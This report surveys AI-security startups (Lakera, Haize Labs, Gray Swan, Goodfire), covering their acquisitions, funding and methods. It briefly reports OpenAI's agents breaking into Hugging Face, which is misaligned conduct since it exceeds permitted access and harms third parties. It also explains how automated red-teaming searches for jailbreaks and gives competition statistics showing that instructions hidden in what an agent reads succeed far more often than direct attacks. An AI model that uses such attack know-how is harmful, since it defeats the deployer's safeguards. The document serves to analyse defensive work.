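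Lakera's price shows how uncertain the terms of these deals can be. NAND Research's *Research Note* put it at $300 million when Check Point announced the purchase. Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in cash, net of the cash Lakera held. Lakera's own cash, payment in shares, or later payments to staff could account for part of the gap, or the first figure may have been wrong. Press reports of other private sales could easily be off by as much.

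Cyata probably cost much less. SecurityWeek, citing the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, reports that Check Point paid about $150 million for three companies, including $85 million for Cyclops. That leaves about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate together.

Some of these startups sold very early. SPLX launched its product in August 2024 and raised a $7 million seed round in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025). Its customers included KPMG, and it said its revenue had grown by an average of 127% a quarter, though from close to zero. Zscaler bought the company before the end of 2025.

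Few of the startups on the product list that Palit and Woods drew up in August 2024 have stayed independent. The list covered tools from nine startups, as well as from Microsoft and Vigil, a small open-source project. At least seven of the nine startups have since been sold: Aim Security, CalypsoAI, Lakera, Prompt Security, Protect AI, Robust Intelligence and WhyLabs. Arthur is an exception. Noma Security and WitnessAI, which were not on the list but sell similar protection, remained independent into 2026. Buyers in this market have included an AI developer, which bought the testing company Promptfoo, as well as security vendors.

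### Why vendors buy, and why startups sell

Check Point could have built its own guardrail, since it already sold a product for controlling how employees use generative AI, and good detectors are free to download. But it was growing slowly and had plenty of money to buy one. It reported revenue of $2.7 billion for 2025, up 6%, and ended the year with $4.3 billion in cash and similar assets. In the quarter when it completed the Lakera purchase, it spent $425 million buying back its own shares, more than twice what it paid for Lakera. If building a guardrail had taken 18 months, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco would have been selling theirs during that time while Check Point had none.

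According to Check Point's announcement, the purchase also brought Lakera's 11 PhDs and a collection of more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf. The data is probably less valuable than it sounds, because Lakera had already published 279,000 of the attacks for anyone to use, and PIGuard had far fewer false alarms without a popular game to collect attacks. A team that can adapt the product to new attacks every day is harder to copy than the data.

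Check Point's customers may have been the strongest reason for the sale. The company says more than 100,000 organisations use its products, and many of them already send their network traffic through its equipment. Adding a guardrail to an existing contract is much easier than persuading a bank's security department to approve an unknown supplier. A startup with a slightly better detector has trouble competing with that advantage, particularly when buyers can't easily tell which detector is better.

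Guardrail startups could also lose customers easily. Lakera promised that a customer could start in five minutes with a single call to its service, but this simplicity also made the product easy to replace. Free competitors were improving as well. In a test on undisguised harmful requests, Lakera Guard detected 89.6% and wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless ones. Alibaba's free Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in the test. OpenAI's free moderation service detected only 74.1%. Under those conditions, a company selling only a guardrail probably couldn't have kept its prices up for long.

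### Lakera after the sale

Lakera's main product is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, though its manual is still on Lakera's website. The product covers agents as well as chatbots. A bank, for example, can list the tools an agent may use, and a detector looks for dangerous actions outside the agent's assigned task. Cyata's software complements the product by finding the agents running in a company and showing what they have access to. Check Point has made Lakera part of a larger set of products for companies that use AI, and those companies are likely to decide what Lakera works on next.

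Check Point also promised to continue the research. Harme (2025) reported in *Check Point acquires Lakera to create AI security centre in Zurich* that Zurich would become the company's global centre for AI security research. Check Point has a good reason to keep Gandalf running, because the attacks it collects help improve the guardrail, but it has less reason to publish them. Lakera was a small company that needed attention from researchers and customers, and releasing a large dataset with a conference paper helped it get noticed. Check Point is already well known, and its competitors could train on anything it released.

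Whether outsiders can test a guardrail also depends on the company that buys its maker. Palit and Woods found 13 products but could test only seven, mainly because vendors of closed products would not take part. Only four of the nine closed products, including Lakera's, had a free trial. Check Point seems to have kept free access after buying Lakera, since Waibl and colleagues used a free tier for their 2026 tests of Lakera Guard. Their published results were much less favorable than the company's own.

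## Haize Labs: automated red teaming, sold to a software holding company

Haize Labs, a New York startup, wrote software to search for attacks, whereas Lakera collected them from people playing a game. Three Harvard graduates, Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li, founded Haize Labs. Accounts differ on whether it was founded in 2023 or 2024, but it was already publishing blog posts in January 2024.

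Haize Labs' best-known early customers were AI developers. On a copy of the company's home page, *Build AI Systems You Can Trust* (2025), Anthropic's lead for adversarial robustness calls the red-teaming service "extremely valuable" and says the results helped Anthropic quickly improve its models' behaviour. An executive at AI21 Labs, which trains the Jamba models, says the findings improved one of its systems. Such improvements are better evidence of the service's value than sales are, but Haize Labs chose the testimonials, and neither customer describes the failures or says how serious they were.

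Haize Labs raised $1.05 million from individual investors, then $12.5 million in a seed round led by General Catalyst, a large American venture capital firm. The company's profile on Simplify, a jobs site, dates the seed round to August 2024. The following month, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr put the valuation at $100 million, but an article reproduced in the Simplify profile found no primary source for that figure. If the figure is right and includes the new money, the seed investors received an eighth of the company.

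### How software searches for failures

Automated red teaming software repeatedly proposes an input, runs it through the target system, scores the output and uses the score to choose the next input.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers can talk its agent into giving financial advice. The software might start with a simulated customer asking which savings account is best. The agent lists the accounts neutrally, and the scorer gives the reply 2 out of 10. In the next attempt, the customer asks what the agent would do in her place. The reply leans towards one account and scores 5, so the software keeps that question, writes 20 variations on it and tries them all. After a few hundred rounds, the bank has a list of conversations in which its agent appears to have given advice.

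The software has to search because it can't try every possible message. Language models read text in pieces, and a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ 20-piece messages. Much of the research on Haize Labs' blog in 2024 was about searching this space more efficiently. In March the company described a version of an attack method from Carnegie Mellon researchers that ran 38 times faster than the original. In October it extended the search to multi-turn conversations. It also argued that more capable models have weaknesses that small ones lack. If so, a developer can't rely on tests of an earlier model.

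Unlike a human red-teaming competition, such as those Gray Swan runs, software can run thousands of attempts overnight without having to attract participants. But it finds only the failures its scorer recognises, so it can miss ones that people might notice without being told to look for them.

Most failures are harder to confirm than those in Lakera's game, where a revealed password proved that an attack had worked. If the agent writes, "Many customers in your position choose the fixed rate," someone has to decide whether that is financial advice. If the scorer doesn't classify it as advice, the search will move away from such replies, and the bank may get a report that shows no failures.

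The opposite mistake gets worse the longer the search runs. Suppose every reply is harmless and deserves 2 out of 10, but the scores follow a bell curve around that mark with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of 10 scores will average about 3.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 5.2, so the agent will seem to get worse even though it hasn't changed. Rescoring the highest-scoring replies would expose these random errors, but not consistent ones. If the scorer gives high scores to replies containing the words "guaranteed return", even when the agent is refusing to promise one, the software will produce hundreds of variations on that refusal.

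Even a correctly scored attack may be a message that no one would type. When Haize Labs and Hugging Face published a ranking of how well models resist attacks in February 2024, Haize Labs complained that many attacks in the research literature were contrived and that simple filters stopped most of them.

### Selling the judge

Haize Labs turned its scorer into a separate product called a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Customers can use a judge without running attacks. It can grade a chatbot's everyday replies, block bad ones as a guardrail, or supply the reward for training a model.

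Judges have known faults, such as a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or sounds more confident. Verdict, Haize Labs' free software library, is meant to reduce such errors by spreading the judgment over several model calls (Kalra and Tang, 2025). A developer can use one call to reason about the question, others to argue opposing sides, and others to check the result. A final step combines the grades, for example by averaging them.

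Averaging helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With three judges and unrelated errors, the typical error falls by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls by only 18%, and even an unlimited number of judges couldn't reduce it by more than 29%. Three copies of one model probably share many of their mistakes, which is a good reason to have some of them argue or check instead of just voting again.

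Kalra and Tang, who both worked at Haize Labs, compared their panels with single models on three public tests. The table includes GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and the best result from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering.

| Test | What the judge decides | Verdict panel | GPT-4o alone | Best o1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Whether a request is safe | 96.44% | 96.00% | 96.00% |
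| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is correct | 63.55% | 56.57% | 75.43% |
| ExpertQA | Whether an answer is factual | 79.17% | 64.67% | 69.91% |

XSTest has 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, many worded to mislead a filter. Kalra and Tang claim the best result so far, but they lead by only two prompts, which is effectively a tie.

On JudgeBench, Kalra and Tang used four calls to GPT-4o to argue for and against each of the two answers, and a fifth to pick the winner. This scored seven points higher than GPT-4o alone but 12 points lower than o1-preview. They write that only the o1 models did better, but in their results Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also slightly ahead, at 64.29%.

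The most impressive result is on ExpertQA, a test of 2,177 questions written by specialists in fields such as medicine and law. Three judges graded each answer, another model call checked each grade, and the panel took the highest of the three results. Kalra and Tang ran only their own system and copied the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, so part of the 14.5-point gap could come from any difference in how they and the leaderboard calculated accuracy.

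All three tests use fixed sets of questions. They don't measure how a judge performs inside an attack loop, where the search keeps returning to the judge's mistakes, or how well it applies a particular bank's definition of financial advice. The models tested are also old now. The JudgeBench result points to a lasting commercial problem, because Haize Labs was selling a better arrangement of other companies' models, and those companies could erase the advantage with their next release.

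Panels are also slow. In *VERA* (2026), a paper on the reliability of model judges, panels of three improved accuracy but took 36 seconds per example with one small model, compared with 14 for a single judge. With a larger model, they took 44 seconds, compared with 12. A bank could accept that delay in overnight testing but not in a guardrail for a live chat.

### From safety to reliability

Haize Labs changed how it described itself as its customers changed. In 2024 it introduced its blog as "Our thoughts on the state of AI safety," and that December it called itself "a leader in AI safety and alignment." By May 2025 it was promising "trust, safety, and reliability" on its home page and offering to move customers' AI applications from trials to production. Red teaming was now one of four products, alongside judging, monitoring and improving a system. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, a profile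 checked against company sources on 28 August 2026, describes it as building AI agents for enterprises with a "Reliability Harness." Three weeks later, Beacon's announcement called it an AI reliability company.

The wording changed gradually. The December 2024 post already mentioned reliability, and an undated Haize Labs job advertisement still referred to making AI "safe, reliable, and production-ready."

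In 2024 Haize Labs was mainly known for attacking systems that other companies had built. By August 2026, according to AI Engineer, it was auditing clients' data, building agents for them, comparing those agents' work with that of human experts, and sharing its knowledge with clients' staff. It had also developed TournO, a training method that scores a model's answers both individually and in small tournaments, and adjusts the balance between the two kinds of score to reduce overfitting. Such overfitting is closely related to the problem in red teaming, since a model in training can also drift towards whatever its scorer rewards by mistake.

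A company that builds an agent has good reason to test it, because the client will complain if the agent fails. But the company is then checking its own work, so the client no longer gets an outside opinion.

Money probably explains much of the shift, since far more enterprises than AI developers need outside help. BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) lists Deloitte, Epic Games and Air Canada as clients, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed Jake Moffatt about his fare, though nothing public connects that case to the contract.

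Haize Labs stayed small, with ten employees according to Built In NYC's undated profile, *Haize Labs*. In late 2025 it signed a two-year lease on 4,679 square feet in Lower Manhattan (Commercial Observer, *AI Platform Haize Labs Takes 5K SF at 74 Broad Street*, 2025), so it doesn't seem to have been preparing to close at the time.

### The sale to Beacon

Beacon announced the purchase on 17 September 2026. Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, runs Beacon. It buys small, profitable software companies and gives them shared AI tools. These companies typically have less than $20 million in annual recurring revenue and serve customers such as campgrounds, youth sports leagues and unions. Beacon owned 45 of them by the time of the sale, up from just over 30 in June, and they serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions.

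The Haize Labs team becomes Beacon's Applied AI Research Group. Tang leads it as vice president of AI research, and Li moves with him, according to *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026). Beacon and Haize Labs did not state a role for Liu. The group will build AI tools that all 45 Beacon companies can use, and test and monitor agents before and after release. It will also work with each company's specialists to define a good result, and develop new AI products to cut paperwork and improve customer service.

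Tang's team had already worked for one of those companies, TrueBallot, whose software handles union elections. The team helped with ballot counting, bringing on new customers and moving TrueBallot's systems to the cloud, according to a Fast Company report cited in Simplify's profile. Haize Labs also ran a free programme for small businesses such as family restaurants and immigration law firms, and BetaKit reports that this was part of what attracted Beacon.

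Beacon and Haize Labs did not disclose the price, whether Beacon paid in cash or shares, or what Tang's team would receive for staying. Haize Labs' revenue is also private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seed investors made a profit. If they did buy at a valuation of $100 million, they would probably have needed a sale price above that to profit. The companies also published no plan for Haize Labs' existing customers.

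General Catalyst led Haize Labs' seed round. It also led Beacon's $225 million Series C with HarbourVest in June 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*. Venture funds need exits and own shares in many companies, so one of those companies can end up buying another. If Beacon paid in shares, General Catalyst exchanged its stake in a small startup for more of a larger company and still has to wait for cash. Even if the price were published, outsiders would learn less about the market from it than from Lakera's price, because an investor in the seller also owned part of the buyer.

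### More users, one fewer outside tester

The sale could bring red teaming to businesses that are unlikely to hire a testing company themselves, such as a campground or the small firm that sells it booking software. Beacon owns that firm, so it can pay for the tools once and install them in every product.

The scorers will be harder to share. According to the article in Simplify's profile, a wrong campsite suggestion and a mistake in a ballot have different consequences, and each product needs its own definition of failure. If a specialist needed two weeks to write and check a scorer for one company, she would need 90 weeks for 45 companies, and Beacon has been buying about one more company each week. Beacon's customers will benefit only if it pays for this work as well as for the software.

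AI developers have probably lost an outside tester, since Tang's team now has 45 companies to look after. They can hire other testers and keep using Verdict, which was released as free software. Haize Labs had also moved a long way towards enterprise work while it was still independent, so the sale may have made little difference to them. The loss of its research is greater, because a research group serving campground and utility software has little reason to study whether stronger models bring new kinds of weakness, a question that matters to developers and the public.

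## Gray Swan: red teaming paid for by AI developers

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, is paid by AI developers to attack their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers still supply most of its revenue, whereas Haize Labs moved away from such customers. Gray Swan collects attacks from people who compete to beat a model, as Lakera does, and sells software that attacks models automatically, as Haize Labs does.

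### From Carnegie Mellon to OpenAI

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, spent about a decade studying how machine-learning systems fail under attack. In 2023 their team showed that software could automatically find ways around the safety training of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Haize Labs later made this method faster. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that the team got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes. The developers have since fixed that flaw.

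The discovery prompted the professors to start a company. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the Bosnian version of a profile of Gray Swan, dates the founding to 2023. It says OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after the launch and used Gray Swan's technology to check whether the o1 models would produce violent content or malicious code. OpenAI released the first o1 model in September 2024, so the launch was probably a public one in mid-2024. The timing matters because Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024.

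### Prize money for attacks

Gray Swan has three products. The Arena is a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. Shade is a model that attacks a customer's system automatically, using the same kind of loop as Haize Labs' software. Cygnal is a guardrail that blocks whatever the customer's policy forbids.

The Arena supplies training data for Shade and Cygnal. If a competitor persuades a shopping agent to buy something it shouldn't, for example, the Arena records the whole exchange, which the company calls a trajectory. Shade can learn from it how to attack similar agents, and Cygnal can learn what to block. When a developer enters a new model, competitors look for attacks that work on it, which produces new training data for both products.

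The Arena's largest published competition, held in 2025, paid $171,800 in prizes and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks. That is less than $3 in prize money for each one, not counting the cost of judging and of running the models. The average competitor earned about $86. Forbes describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and made $10,000. He started because he found it funny to watch a model fail. Unlike Lakera's players, Arena competitors try to obtain medical records or trigger forbidden purchases. These goals are much closer to what a criminal would want from a bank's agent.

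How much data Gray Swan has is unclear. In its funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company claims more than a million "high-quality" trajectories from over 15,000 people. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* puts the number of people at 23,000, perhaps because that page was updated later. The company's biggest published competition produced 62,000 successful attacks, so it must either be counting many failed attacks or have collected far more successful ones in other contests. Failed attacks are still useful, since Shade can learn from them what not to try.

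Investors treat the trajectories as Gray Swan's property. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* calls them the company's "defensible asset". But the competitors who wrote the attacks and the developers who supplied the models, some of them unreleased, could each have rights that limit what Gray Swan may do with the data. A developer might not want attacks on its unreleased model to end up in a product that its rivals use. Any such limits depend on the Arena's terms and on each developer's contract, and those contracts are private.

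The data may also lose value quickly, because developers can train new models to resist old attacks. Gray Swan therefore has to keep holding competitions, and it needs developers to keep letting it use their newest models.

### The agent competition of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition on the Arena with the UK's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. Each model acted as an agent in 44 invented scenarios, with simulated tools and written rules about what it must not do. Competitors didn't know which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the institute and elsewhere, reports that competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 rule violations, and that every model broke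 the rules in every kind of task.

That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The researchers also calculated success rates per session, which were higher, probably because a competitor could make several attempts in each one.

| Violation | Attacker writes to the agent | Instructions hidden in what the agent reads | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
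| Adopting a harmful objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often as direct messages, and the gap was widest for prohibited actions. A bank should therefore worry more about the documents and payment references its agent reads than about what customers type.

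An AI judge made the first decision on each attempt, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart could review appeals. Gray Swan announced in *Latest News* on 2 April, four days before the competition ended, that the American institute had joined. Competitors had reason to appeal when the judge rejected a real success but not when it accepted a false one, so the count of 62,000 may be somewhat high. The researchers used a stricter judge when they later chose 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark.

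They ran the benchmark on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With a single attack per task, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks. With ten attacks per task, most models broke the rules in nearly all tasks. These rates are much higher than the competition's because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. They show how well a good attack carries over to other models, but not how often an average attacker would succeed.

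Stronger models did only slightly better. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it wasn't much harder to attack. Two small OpenAI models of similar ability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed considerably in how well they resisted attacks. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Anthropic's Claude models resisted best overall, so a developer's choices probably matter more than the general ability of its models. The tested models are now more than a year old. Kolter told Forbes in 2026 that agents had become much smarter and now check for injected instructions, which may mean ability has started to help.

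Attacks that beat the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too. This helps Gray Swan's business, because an attack found on one developer's model can be used to test another's, and each new customer makes the collection of attacks more useful to the others. A bank that runs two models from different developers gets less protection than it might hope.

The competition measured what agents do when somebody attacks them. Contests of this kind aren't designed to find misbehaviour that no outside attacker asked for, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That kind of misbehaviour is closer to what worries many safety researchers.

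### Why a 1% failure rate is high

A model that resists 99% of attacks sounds safe, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that it fails is 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. The last row of the table uses the average success rate from the 2025 competition.

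| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If a developer cuts the success rate of attacks from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average. That would discourage someone typing by hand, but software can make 1,000 attempts overnight. The attempts can also come from many people. If a bank's agent faces 1,000 attacks a month and resists 99.9% of them, the bank has a 63% chance of at least one successful attack each month.

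Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the 1% is an average across tasks, half of which the attacker can never crack and half of which the attacker cracks 2% of the time. On a task picked at random, 100 attempts then succeed at least once only 43% of the time. But skilled attackers learn from their failures, which makes their later attempts better. The benchmark results after ten attacks roughly matched the formula, which predicts 89% at a 20% success rate per attack. Most models failed in nearly all tasks.

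A developer can also reduce attempts, for example by closing accounts that keep triggering alarms. Either way, a test result means little without the number of attempts allowed.

### System cards

The public learns about Gray Swan's work mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and what they did about them. Link says that 11 recent cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cite the company, and that developers use its benchmarks in pre-release safety evaluations. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, written by an investor, claims that Gray Swan was the only outside security company named in the card for Anthropic's Mythos model.

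A card is more informative when it includes results from a test the developer didn't write. The researchers behind the 2025 competition planned to keep their benchmark's leaderboard private and refresh it with new attacks, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. But the developer still writes the card, pays the tester and decides which results to include. A citation doesn't show whether the developer changed the model because of the test. Forbes says the Arena helps find and fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them, but the only fix it describes is for the flaw from 2023.

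The citations are worth money to Gray Swan. Wing Venture Capital argues that many security companies can list Anthropic or OpenAI as customers, but few appear in the documents those developers publish to show that their models are safe. The firm expects banks and hospitals to want the same tests for their own AI agents.

### A $40 million round and a short list of customers

On 28 May 2026 Gray Swan announced a $40 million Series A led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and an earlier investor, Magarac Venture Partners, also took part. Forbes reported a valuation of $200 million. If that figure includes the new money, the round's investors bought a fifth of the company.

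Gray Swan claims "over 20 customers" among developers and large enterprises. Forbes counts 20 large business clients, but it isn't clear whether that includes the developers. Madrona says Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters. Without a starting figure, that could mean growth from $100,000 to $1 million or from $2 million to $20 million, and one large contract with a developer could explain much of it.

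Forbes and Madrona together name seven developers as customers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and ByteDance. If these seven supplied 70% of revenue in equal parts and 14 enterprises split the rest equally, losing one developer would cost Gray Swan as much as losing four or five enterprises. The real shares are private and probably less equal, which would make the largest customer even more important.

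Gray Swan can't easily replace a customer of that size, because very few companies train models at this level. Each also has its own red team and could do more of the testing itself. A tester in this position has a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, even if nobody asks it to. Having seven developers as customers is still safer than having one, especially since they compete and a reputation for going easy on one would put off the others.

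The new money is partly meant to reduce this dependence by funding sales to enterprises. In that market, Cygnal competes with guardrails from Check Point, Cisco and other security vendors that already have enterprise customers. Link says Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products but gives no measurements.

Snowflake gives Gray Swan a way around the vendors' advantage. It has built Cygnal into its platform, where customers can turn it on without moving their data. Snowflake also uses Gray Swan's software to test two of its own agents, for example to see whether hidden instructions would make them send confidential earnings figures to an outsider. Anupam Datta, the TruEra founder who is now a researcher at Snowflake, praised the software to Forbes. Since Snowflake is a customer, a sales partner and, through its venture fund, a shareholder, his praise is weaker evidence than an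 ordinary customer's would be.

### Kolter's post at OpenAI

When Kolter joined OpenAI's board, OpenAI disclosed that he was chief technical advisor to Gray Swan. He is now Gray Swan's chief scientist. In September 2024 he became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led an earlier version of the committee. Fortune (2024) linked Altman's removal to concerns about conflicts of interest, though Kolter had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tests to OpenAI.

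Kolter still chairs the committee. OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, confirmed this when it announced that safety researcher Paul Christiano would join. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, Kolter has sat only on the nonprofit's board, with the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings. California and Delaware required this separation so that the committee's chair would owe nothing to OpenAI's shareholders, but the requirement doesn't cover the conflict of interest that arises when the chair's company earns money from OpenAI.

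Suppose OpenAI asks the committee to approve a model, and part of the evidence is a Gray Swan test that found few failures. If Kolter doubts the test, he has to question his own company's work. If he asks for more testing, Gray Swan may get the contract. If he delays the release, he may annoy one of Gray Swan's largest customers. Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Kolter, as its chief scientist, could learn things about these rivals that would be useful to OpenAI. None of this shows that he has acted badly. But outsiders have to trust that he is independent, and he holds one of the few posts with the power to stop a release.

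Wing Venture Capital, a Gray Swan investor, treats the post as an advantage, saying competitors can't copy a chief scientist "embedded at the center of frontier AI governance" by hiring. If the post helps Gray Swan win business, he has a financial reason to keep it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, raises a similar concern about two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. In Kolter's case, OpenAI is his company's customer. The report also says OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The public therefore can't tell whether Kolter recuses himself when the committee considers Gray Swan's results or when OpenAI renews the contract.

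Neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan appears to have answered this objection directly. OpenAI can fairly say that it disclosed the connection from the start. Another defence is that few people understand attacks on AI models as well as Kolter does, and most who do have worked for a developer or sold something to one. Kolter told The Bradford Era in 2024, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." An outside tester is better than none, but the person who helps run it doesn't also have to judge its customer.

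The best evidence in Kolter's favour is his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that the reasons for the delays are not public. If a Gray Swan test led to either delay, that would be unusually strong evidence that a safety startup had changed what a developer released, but Kolter would also have been acting on his own company's findings.

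The committee's lack of support makes the problem worse. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the business. A part-time committee without such staff depends heavily on evidence from OpenAI and the testers OpenAI pays. With little effort, OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a rule that another member leads the review whenever Gray Swan's work is part of the evidence. Kolter could also sell his stake, if he has one. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder and the head of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, chose to give up his in 2024.

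## Goodfire: interpretability as a product

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, sells tools for reading and changing what happens inside AI models, whereas Gray Swan attacks them from outside. Eric Ho, its chief executive, and Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had founded. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had set up the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. When Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round in August 2024, it described itself as a public benefit corporation that aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Safety researchers share that concern far more than banks do, but most of the customers Goodfire has named came to it for other reasons.

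### Features, probes and steering

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but a single activation rarely has an obvious meaning. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that the model stores concepts in combinations of neurons, the units that produce the activations. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A model with 5,000 neurons has about 12.5 million such pairs, so it could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

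A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt one, fᵢ is the strength of feature i (never below zero), and λ sets the penalty for using features. With λ at 0.1, a description that uses three features with a combined strength of 4 and leaves an error of 0.5 costs 0.9. A description that uses 40 features with a combined strength of 30 and leaves an error of only 0.1 costs 3.1. The training therefore favours the less accurate description, which a person has some hope of understanding.

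The features come without labels, so someone has to look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. Goodfire explains in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* that it used software to write these labels for an early project on one of Meta's Llama models. Goodfire also found that training the autoencoder on a large collection of chatbot conversations produced the most useful features for chat.

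Researchers can also use a feature to steer a model. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in one of their models that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). This was better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of features doesn't explain all of a model's computations or make the model safer by itself.

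Probes are simpler. A researcher collects examples of, say, harmful and harmless requests, records the activations from one layer, and fits a standard statistical model called logistic regression. Two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat this as the baseline that cleverer methods have to beat. The probe's estimate of the probability of harm is

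p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of activations, w·x multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. With only three activations, weights of 2, −1 and 3, and b at −2, a request that produces activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 gets a total of 1.3 and a probability of 79%. Another that produces 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 gets −1.8 and 14%. This takes almost no computing, because the model has already produced the activations. The drawback is that the researcher must know what to look for and have labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder might turn up something nobody thought to ask about.

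### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire released its first product, Ember, in December 2024. Customers could send text to Llama 3.3 70B and see which features the text activated. According to a profile by Contrary Research, they could then adjust those features, such as "conciseness", from a sidebar. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted service of its kind.

Before opening Ember to the public, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour. Removing them was sensible, since customers could otherwise have strengthened harmful features, but it left the standard product without the features of most interest to safety researchers. Those researchers could apply by email to study them, according to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*. In January 2025 the company released the autoencoders behind Ember for free, as it had promised at launch, with *Announcing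 Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A customer with enough computing power could then do much of the same work without paying Goodfire.

Autoencoders also turned out to be less useful than many researchers had hoped. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on seemingly unrelated text. According to Astral Codex Ten, autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Goodfire's staff conceded on the podcast Latent Space that probes on the raw activations sometimes do better than probes on an autoencoder's features. They also described a live deployment at Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce company, to detect personal data.

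The trouble may arise partly because a list of separate features leaves out how concepts are arranged. In some networks, the days of the week lie in a circle, so that a simple rotation turns Monday into Tuesday (The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*). An autoencoder that finds seven unrelated features misses the rotation the network uses to compute. Goodfire has since worked on methods that look for such shapes, and has developed another that removes parts of a model one at a time to see which affect the answer. Balsam now expects researchers to need several tools rather than one.

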